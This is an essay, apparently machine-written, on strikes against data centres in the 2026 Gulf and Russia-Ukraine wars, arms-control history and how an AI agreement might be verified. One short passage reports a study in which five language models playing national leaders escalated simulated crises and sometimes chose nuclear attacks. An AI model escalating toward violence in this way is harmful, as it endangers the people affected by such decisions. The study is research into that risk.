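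## Whether AI data centres can be defended

Guards can do little against armed forces, which attacked data centres in two wars in 2026, first around the Persian Gulf and later in Ukraine and Russia. Iran's attacks in the Gulf were probably the first air strikes deliberately aimed at data centres, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026).

The attacks took place during two wars that were already under way, and the buildings mostly ran ordinary services such as payments, taxis and office software, with some AI work alongside. None was a preventive strike on a project close to superintelligence, so the attacks are weak evidence about whether a rival would start a war to stop an AI project. They are better evidence of how easily a drone can put a data centre out of action, and of what the two sides do next.

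### The Gulf

On 1 March, soon after an American and Israeli attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone struck near an Amazon centre in Bahrain and damaged it. According to the company's account in The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. The strikes disrupted about 60 of Amazon's cloud services, and banking, payment and delivery apps failed across the region.

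Amazon spent six months trying to recover its customers' data. In September it gave up on data that existed only at two of the sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers had already resumed work elsewhere from backups.

Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran attacked the Bahrain centre to find out how such places helped the enemy's military and intelligence services. The American military runs some of its computing on Amazon's cloud, including intelligence work with Claude, but Kahn found no confirmation that the strikes affected this computing. According to Delo's *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih*, it is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the Bahrain centre in March.

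Iran's Revolutionary Guards also published a list of 29 technology targets in the region. According to iDNES.cz, their owners included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. A project as large as Stargate UAE, an AI campus under construction near Abu Dhabi, can't rely on secrecy. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening the campus and showing its location on a map. The location had not been public, but The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters.

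The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but the fighting resumed. On 21 July the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. Nobody could verify this at the time, according to Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*. Satellite images later showed serious damage, but Amazon declined to comment, according to TVN24's *Nowy front wojny. Oto cele ataków Iranu*. (TVN24 dates the first Bahrain attack to 30 April, which conflicts with Amazon's own statements in March.)

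Iran said it carried out the July strike because Amazon supplied cloud services to American military intelligence. It also called the strike revenge for an American attack the day before on an unfinished nuclear power station at Darkhovin, as Rzeczpospolita's *Niespodziewany cel irańskiego ataku. Ucierpieć miał Amazon* reports.

The United States apparently hit an Iranian data centre as well, according to iDNES.cz, which draws on CNN but gives no location, date or details of damage. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if fighting broke out again.

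### Ukraine and Russia

Russia attacked several data centres in Kyiv during September. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) lists sites belonging to De Novo, New-Telco, United DC, Vodafone and Omega Telecom. It also lists an attack in early October on a centre that served the bank UkrSibbank. The Russian defence ministry said the centres processed intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces or carried official communications. CNews repeats these claims without independent evidence. It also reports that several Ukrainian internet and hosting companies had trouble providing services after strikes on the Parkovy centre and an office of the mobile operator Kyivstar.

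A strike on 23 September destroyed a Kyiv data centre owned by the hosting company MiroHost. Only about one customer in 20 was affected, because the company had reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia to take over. MiroHost's president gave this account to Chris Stokel-Walker of *Scientific American*, and Interfax-Ukraine published the article in Ukrainian as *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів*.

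In October Ukrainian drones attacked Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine. They struck its data centres at Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir in less than a week and knocked out three of its five sites. Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank’s data center for the first time* (2026) reports that most Yandex services suffered outages, as did websites that rented space in the buildings. Russians had trouble making payments, sending email and finding their way around. Rebuilding could take up to six months if there were no further strikes.

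The Kaluga site could draw 63 megawatts, and Russian state media admitted that several of its modules were out of service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. All three of Yandex's working supercomputers were in the centres that Ukraine hit. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* reports that Yandex had not said whether the supercomputers survived. Ukraine described the strikes as a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. President Volodymyr Zelensky suggested that the strikes had also reduced Russian bot activity on social media, but others soon disputed this.

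On 14 October drones reached Balakovo, 650–700 km from the Ukrainian border, where Sberbank was building a centre for Russia's largest supercomputer. The attack on the city killed one person and damaged several homes, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026). Sberbank confirmed the strike and said its services were running normally. LB.ua's *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026) reports problems with the bank's GigaChat model and other services. By its count, Ukraine hit six of the 12 large data centres of Yandex, Sberbank and the internet company VK that month.

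Russia continued its attacks on 2 December, when its drones hit a data centre in Dnipro. The defence ministry said the centre supplied the Ukrainian army with fast internet for handling intelligence and satellite images. CNews had no information about the damage.

### What protection costs

Data centres are large, fixed and hard to hide. An attacker can disable the servers by hitting the cooling units outside, because the servers overheat without them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, says that knocking out some of the chillers can take a whole site offline.

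A computer scientist interviewed in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) says the cheapest protection is a copy of the data somewhere else. The copy has to be far away. Amazon divides each region into "availability zones", separate data centres with their own power and cooling, so that customers can keep working if one fails. This protects well against accidents. If each of three zones had a 1% chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others, two or more would fail together on about one day in 3,400. But an enemy can attack two at once, and Iran hit two of the three zones in the Emirates.

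Backups protect an AI project less well than they protect a bank. A developer that has stored its model's weights elsewhere keeps the model if somebody destroys its data centre, but it still loses the chips it needs to train the next one. Yandex's supercomputers, for example, use Nvidia A100 chips, which sanctions make hard for Russia to replace. An American company could buy chips more easily, but it would still have to wait for them to arrive and install them. Each extra copy of the weights also gives spies another place to steal them from.

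Spreading the computers over more sites protects the hardware too. Yandex lost three of its five centres. If it had divided the same computing equally among 20, it would have lost 15% of that computing in three strikes. However, training one large model across many distant sites is harder than training it in one place, and whoever supplies the air defence would have to cover 20 sites instead of five.

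Building underground in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice as much as building on the surface, according to a bunker dealer interviewed by Jones. A shelter for an average data centre might cost $200 million, excluding power, cooling and servers. Converting an old bunker can be cheaper, and the same dealer had priced a 54,000-square-foot one at $45 million.

Companies that spend tens of billions on AI could afford to build data centres underground, but the delay may be a bigger problem than the cost. An underground centre takes more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years for an ordinary one. A developer only a few months ahead of its rivals could lose its lead during the extra construction time. Buried servers would still need power and a way to release their heat, and a state with large enough bombs could attack the bunker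 itself, as the United States did at Fordow.

Owners can also put screens around generators and cooling equipment, hang nets over a site to hinder aerial reconnaissance, and install radar, cameras and radio sensors to detect drones. None of these will stop a cruise missile. Owners generally need official permission to jam or shoot down a drone, and some newer drones do not send radio signals.

That leaves air defence to the state, which has other things to protect. Jesse Marks, whom Jones also cites, argues that data centres are no more vulnerable to missiles than the refineries and desalination plants that Gulf states have defended for years, and that the practical question is whether governments include them in the same defences. Including them would help, but large attacks can still overwhelm the defenders. More than 900 drones attacked Russia on the night of the Balakovo strike, according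 to Radio Svoboda's *Дроны атаковали дата-центр Сбербанка и металлургический завод в Балакове*. If Russia had shot down 95% of them, at least 45 would still have got through.

A company can therefore pay for copies, extra sites, concrete, screens and sensors itself, but it needs the state for anything that shoots or jams.

### How owners, governments and insurers reacted

The United Arab Emirates had planned to put five gigawatts of AI computing on a single ten-square-mile campus. It now expects to spread most of that capacity around the country, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The first phase, a $30 billion cluster that includes Stargate UAE, will probably continue at the original site with more protection against air attack. Officials are considering underground buildings for other parts and mountain sites for military data. The new design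 includes interceptors for drones and missiles, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and spare power and cooling. Reuters could not find out what the changes would cost or how long they would take. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said only that work was going to plan.

Russia has put more pressure on owners. A decree that President Vladimir Putin signed in August lets the state take over the running of poorly protected facilities. The October strikes are weak evidence for some commentators' conclusion that Sberbank had protected its centres better than Yandex, because the Sberbank site was unfinished and damage to it would have interrupted few services. The digital ministry said it was discussing protection with the military.

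Russian companies are also looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions*. They have few options at home because customers already use nearly 90% of Russia's cloud capacity, by one industry estimate. Putin has ordered private data centres to reserve 10% of their capacity, which the government can claim at 24 hours' notice. A company that relies on the state for protection in wartime may therefore lose some of its computing capacity to the state.

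Insurance will not make up for weak physical defences, because ordinary property policies usually exclude war and owners need separate cover. TVN24 quotes Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh as saying that some insurers refuse certain risks and some clients are reconsidering whether to build at all. The Hong Kong newspaper am730 quotes an underwriter who describes data centres as large warehouses full of very expensive equipment that nobody can do much to harden against bombs. Premiums give owners a reason to build in safer countries, which may protect a company better than anything it could add to a building in the Gulf.

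### When a data centre is a lawful target

The main rule comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. An attacker may strike an object only if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Even then, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with that advantage, and the attacker must take precautions to reduce it. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States and Iran have not ratified it, but most lawyers think its basic rules on targets bind every state.

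Commercial ownership does not make a data centre immune from lawful attack. If an army uses it to process intelligence or choose targets, it can become a military objective even while it serves banks and hospitals. Outsiders can rarely tell which centres hold military data, because, as Berkeley professor Andrew Reddie told CNN, the buildings are not labelled to show it. Iran's claim about Bahrain is also doubtful because of American rules on data storage. Rzeczpospolita, citing the website Just Security, reports that these rules require contractors to keep government and military data in the United States or on American bases abroad. Keeping it at a commercial centre in the Gulf would need special permission. Amazon has not said whether it had any such data there.

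Economic damage is a weaker justification. Goldman (2026), in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, describes a strategy of responding to military strength by inflicting economic damage. Most lawyers would not accept such damage as a military advantage. The American military takes a broader view and counts industries that sustain an enemy's war effort as possible targets. An enemy could use the same argument to justify attacking American cloud companies. The protocol also forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so Ukraine's strikes on Yandex need a better legal defence than the fact that Russia had hit Ukrainian centres first. Ukraine's supporters argue that Russian centres process intelligence and coordinate military supplies, which could be a defence if it was true of the buildings Ukraine hit.

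The law complicates an AI developer's choice of customers and defences. Selling a model to an army can help make the data centre that runs it a lawful target. So can close cooperation with the military, which a defence executive recommended to companies after the July strike, according to The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims*. A military air-defence battery beside the building would itself be a target, but it may still be worth having, because Iran and Russia attacked data centres without any public proof that armies were using them.

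### Protection or retaliation

The attacks strengthen the case for protection, especially ordinary precautions like those MiroHost bought in advance. Its Kyiv building was a total loss, yet about 95% of its customers escaped harm. Some Amazon customers who had kept everything in the same region permanently lost their data. However, MiroHost's work was unusually easy to move. An AI developer with a huge training cluster could not rent a replacement in Slovakia.

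The threat of retaliation has a poor record of deterring attacks in these wars. Iran attacked an American company's buildings although the United States could hit back much harder, and did. Ukraine's October strikes did far more damage to online services than Russia's had, partly because Russia concentrates its computing in fewer places. Russian drones still hit Dnipro seven weeks later. Russia might have attacked more centres if Ukraine had not responded. Both sides had also been bombing power stations and refineries for years, so neither had much left to threaten. The threat of retaliation should be much stronger between two nuclear powers at peace, but these wars did not test that.

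The strikes in the war between Russia and Ukraine show how quickly data centres can become accepted targets. Each side cited the other's military use or earlier attacks, and within weeks Ukraine was striking a building that was not yet in service. Ukraine attacked openly, during a war, against a country well behind the leaders in AI, and killed at least one person. Supporters of deterrence by sabotage could cite this as proof that a state can wreck a rival's AI hardware, but it doesn't show how the United States or China would respond.

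None of the companies had its own weapons. Amazon probably could not have bought anything that would have deterred Iran, given that the American armed forces had not. Interceptors might have saved Amazon's buildings, but a government would have had to supply or authorise them.

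## Whether rivals can agree not to arm

Governments that cannot protect every data centre could instead agree not to attack them, or agree to limit what happens inside. Such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this puzzling, because rivals could often negotiate the same outcome without paying for the weapons. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, is incomplete, since a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. They argue that states refuse this access because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is keeping its word may also see enough to help somebody attack it.

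Iraq faced this problem after 1991. To prove that it had given up its forbidden weapons, it would have had to open to inspectors Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that had hidden its weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam's life, the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the inspectors, and American officials concluded that he still had weapons to hide.

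The amount of inspection an agreement needs depends on how fast a cheat could finish and how much it would gain. A simplified version of the formula in Coe and Vaynman shows why. Suppose keeping an agreement is worth 10 more to a state than letting it collapse. A secret weapons programme costs 1 per period and has a 10% chance of succeeding in that period. Success would leave the state 30 better off than if the agreement had collapsed. If t is the chance that the other side spots an unfinished programme, cheating does not pay when

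10 × (0.1 + 0.9t) ≥ 0.1 × 30 − 1.

The left side is what the cheat can expect to lose when the agreement ends, and the right side is its expected gain from the weapon minus the cost. Here t needs to be only 11%. If the programme has a 30% chance of succeeding in each period, t has to be at least 71%. If the weapon is also worth 60 instead of 30, even certain detection would not deter cheating, because the expected gain is 17 and the cheat cannot lose more than 10. More frequent checks would help by giving the cheat less time to finish the weapon between checks.

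### Battleships

Battleships suited arms control because they were slow to build and hard to hide. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain and the United States each accepted a limit of 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers. Japan accepted 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the five countries also stopped building such ships for ten years. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, had opened the conference by proposing that the three largest navies scrap 66 built or unfinished ships, totaling nearly 1.9 million tons. The three countries carried out most of his proposal.

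The treaty had no inspectors. The British Admiralty thought it would soon hear about any new battleship, and the French and Americans agreed that nobody could hide one. Spies might miss a ship that was slightly too heavy, but that would hardly change the balance of power. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, because factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers and only inspectors could have monitored them. British ministers feared that inspectors would discover how low their stocks of war material had fallen. American officials worried that Japan would learn how weakly they had defended the Philippines.

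Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of its rivals', although Germany had refused a similar position when Haldane visited Berlin in 1912. The Japanese navy already consumed nearly a third of the government's budget, and Japan could not have won a race against American shipyards. In return, Britain and the United States promised not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams, so Hughes knew how much its delegates would concede.

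Competition then moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number. A treaty signed in London in 1930 limited their numbers too. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. Its rivals therefore had two years' warning before the limits expired at the end of 1936. Japan and Italy had built some cruisers heavier than allowed, but the limits on battleships had lasted for almost 15 years.

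### The order of steps in 1946

Atomic energy was harder to control, because a country could run reactors for electricity and secretly use the material for bombs. Early in 1946, Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official in the State Department, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, oversaw a report on the problem. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that inspection alone would fail and proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Any government that did such work itself would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to judge its motives. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country could gain a monopoly by seizing the plants on its own soil.

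Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a stricter version to the United Nations that June, adding punishments that no great power could veto. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would destroy their bombs within three months and work out the controls afterwards. Baruch's order would have shown foreigners where Soviet uranium and factories were when only the Americans had bombs, while Gromyko's would have ended the American monopoly in exchange for a promise. A United Nations commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

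A better order of steps might not have saved the Baruch Plan, since Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb and probably would not have stopped. Still, a country ahead in AI that offered to share control once inspections were working would be making much the same offer as Baruch did, because its rivals would have to expose their projects while it kept its lead.

### Limits on missile defence

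By the 1970s satellites could do much of what inspectors would do. Coe and Vaynman think this is why a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964 but similar talks succeeded in 1972. Those talks produced the ABM Treaty, which let each superpower protect only two areas, with 100 interceptors at each. The superpowers later cut this to one area each. The limits were meant to calm the fear that defences would encourage a first strike.

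The superpowers had motives for arms control besides calming fear. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that President Richard Nixon's negotiators pursued disarmament, stability and an American advantage at the same time. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds that the superpowers used arms control to protect their joint dominance of world politics. The United States and China may therefore be able to reach an agreement on AI before they trust each other, provided each sees some advantage in it.

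The ABM Treaty survived a serious Soviet violation, and it ended because the United States no longer wanted it. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar was illegal and later took it down. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal, which took effect in June 2002. He said that the country needed defences against terrorists and hostile states. Russia responded by abandoning a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Six months' notice might give less protection in an AI agreement, because a country might be able to finish a powerful AI system in that time, whereas a missile shield would probably take longer to build.

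Satellites could not keep track of missiles on trucks, so the treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles in 1987 needed inspectors. American negotiators first demanded access to any site at any time, but then realised they did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same access to American factories. They settled for closer monitoring of one factory in each country. A sensor there could show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. The treaty collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a new missile that violated it.

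### The secret germ weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, weeks before the superpowers signed the ABM Treaty. The convention banned countries from making or keeping germ weapons, but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, and within about two years created Biopreparat, which developed germ weapons under the cover of civilian vaccine and drug research. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

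In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. Western intelligence suspected a weapons accident but did not learn how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

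Soviet leaders could cheat for so long because a vaccine factory and a germ weapons factory can use the same equipment. Spies could count battleships in a dockyard, but they could learn little from seeing a fermentation tank. Other countries spent years negotiating a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials said inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would put the secrets of drug companies and biological defence laboratories at risk. AI is more like germ weapons than battleships, because the same data centre can train a model for drug research or for war.

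### What remains after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Satellite images show how many missile silos there are but not how many warheads each missile carries, so the treaty relied on inspectors. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries with no binding limits on their arsenals (Averre, 2026, *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*). Older arrangements, such as a 1988 agreement to give notice of missile tests, make surprises less likely but do not limit the arsenals.

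President Trump wants a new nuclear arms agreement that includes China. He raised the idea with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the first meeting of all three leaders. They promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* reports that they set no timetable and agreed no cuts. According to Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, and China wants both to make large cuts before it accepts any limit. A ratio based on present arsenals would leave China with about an eighth as many warheads as either of them. Japan came to resent a less unequal ratio, which allowed it three-fifths as many battleships as Britain or the United States. The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia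 will be very hard* reports that the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, so Beijing may think it will get better terms by waiting.

### What inspectors would have to check in AI

An agreement on AI could limit chips, data centres, the training of new models, or what armed forces do with the models. Advanced chips are the easiest to monitor because very few factories can make them. A shared register could record who owns each chip, and inspectors could ask to see a random sample. If a country had secretly moved 1% of its registered chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. Manufacturers could also build chips that show roughly where they are. If a chip with a secure digital key answers a signal within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 km of the sender, because light travels 3,000 km in that time and the signal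 has to go there and back.

No such register exists, and it would miss smuggled chips and any that a country made in secret. American export controls may slow China down, but they are also part of the reason it is trying to build its own chip industry, which foreigners cannot monitor. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, is the best that China can buy under licence and that Chinese companies have ordered few of them.

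Large data centres are hard to hide, but the people who use them may not own them. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train AI in rented data centres. An inspector who counted only computers in China would have missed this work.

To check how an owner had used the chips, inspectors would need records of the training itself. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Inspectors would take snapshots from a random sample of chips, then ask the owner for the training records and rerun small parts of the work to see whether the results matched. This could reveal a forbidden training run even if the owner lied about it. But the check would require access to the owner's code and data, which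 neither the United States nor China would want to give the other's inspectors. The two countries could instead use a computer they both trusted to report only whether the rules had been broken, but they would first have to agree on how to build and guard it. A limit based on computing power would also need regular revision, because better methods let developers do more with fewer chips.

Military use is the hardest to verify. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with verification under the 1987 missile treaty. The banned Soviet SS-20 missiles looked like the permitted SS-25 from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show what an AI system will do in a war. Researchers are learning to interpret how models work internally, but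 experts do not yet agree on what the results prove.

Fujimoto and Benz therefore want AI researchers to lead the development of new verification methods. They expect that formal limits may have to wait, and recommend starting with confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about military AI. Governments have reason to begin soon. When Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models play national leaders in simulated crises, all five tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. A simulation is weak evidence about a real war, but no government would want its own systems or its rival's to behave like that.

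### A cartel of leaders

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think that direct limits on AI will fail. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military AI look alike and are part of nearly everything. To check compliance, inspectors would have to see a large share of a country's economic and military secrets. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can visit a power station without learning much about the country's tanks or aircraft.

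One proposal is for the leading states and companies to form a cartel that makes military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI. Its members could require armed forces to use special chips and separate networks, put a digital mark on their AI systems, and keep records of how those systems reach decisions. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the same rules to buy its military technology. The members would still compete, but they would have a better idea of their rivals' military AI.

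Companies might join for commercial reasons, since governments are large customers and can refuse to buy from anyone who stays out. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the American chemical industry supported the ban on chemical weapons partly because companies left outside it stood to lose $600 million a year in sales. Separate military networks could also protect civilian data centres in wartime, because an attacker would find it harder to claim that a centre holding bank records was helping an army.

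A digital mark identifies only the systems of people willing to use it. A cheat could run an unmarked military model in an ordinary data centre, much as Biopreparat hid weapons work among vaccines. Vaynman and Volpe rely on audits to catch this, and they admit that the cartel would work only if secret advantages were small and short-lived. The cartel would also fail if the first country to reach AGI could use it to eliminate its rivals. The proposal therefore suits gradual AI progress, but offers little help against the sudden, decisive lead that makes some people want to arm.

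The RAND study of American and Chinese choices, in which the two countries end up sabotaging each other, has only one round, so neither can punish cheating later. Repetition makes restraint easier. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, mutual restraint was worth 4, arming alone 5 and arming together 2. If the two sides play again and again, and each period counts for 90% of the one before, permanent restraint is worth 40. A state that cheats for n periods before its rival notices, after which both arm for good, gets

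50 − 30 × 0.9ⁿ.

This exceeds 40 only if the cheating stays hidden for more than ten periods. So even slow detection would be enough to deter cheating, provided the cheat cannot win outright before its rival notices.

### The moves of 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies called for international coordination in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed a more detailed plan in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate how fast they moved, and governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators regardless of what its competitors did. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk said Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together. Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed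 was a strong, smart president.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty. None of the measures limits how quickly a company may develop AI.

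The United States and China made more progress on avoiding accidents than on limiting AI. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent later said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A warning channel and shared testing methods reveal few secrets, which may be why they came first.

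After the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent announced they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, says more generally that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent didn't describe any way to check whether either country was keeping the agreement. Even an inspector in the command post might not be able to tell whether an officer was making a decision or just approving whatever the computer recommended.

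Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Beijing objected and threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the two leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. The two countries had a way to warn each other and a promise about human control, but they had not agreed to limit chips, data centres or training. The leaders' next meeting was due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

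### The case against slowing down

Some people oppose any agreement to slow AI because they think delay does great harm. The American investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that AI will save lives, so if governments hold it back, people will die of things it could have prevented. On this view, people who support a pause to prevent possible deaths ignore the deaths that the pause itself would cause.

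Others think a lead is the only reliable protection. Bessent said that American laboratories must stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are already using for cyberattacks. If an agreement slowed only the countries that obeyed it, the world's most powerful AI might end up with whoever was most willing to cheat. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that hostile states will not give up weapons they need for their political goals. It also says that the United States is reluctant to accuse others of cheating for fear of ending the negotiations, so it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

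Opponents of a slowdown also distrust the companies that ask for one, because today's leading firms could write rules that new competitors cannot afford to follow and justify them as safety measures. Vaynman and Volpe, who want those firms in a cartel, acknowledge this danger.

The Soviet germ weapons programme strongly supports the sceptics, because the cheating went on for years and the treaty gave nobody a way to investigate it. The naval and missile defence treaties are evidence against the broader claim that hostile states never accept limits on weapons they care about. Both held for many years between countries that distrusted each other, because each side could see a serious violation by the other in time to respond. Andreessen's argument about lost lives applies to a ban on all new AI, which would delay medicines, but not to a rule against letting AI launch a major attack without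 human approval.

The argument for keeping a lead depends on how large the lead is. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own advanced chips. If that gave the United States an equally long lead in AI, it could slow down for a while without losing that lead and check whether China did the same. If the lead in AI is only a few months, slowing down alone would be risky, but so would relying on that lead for safety.
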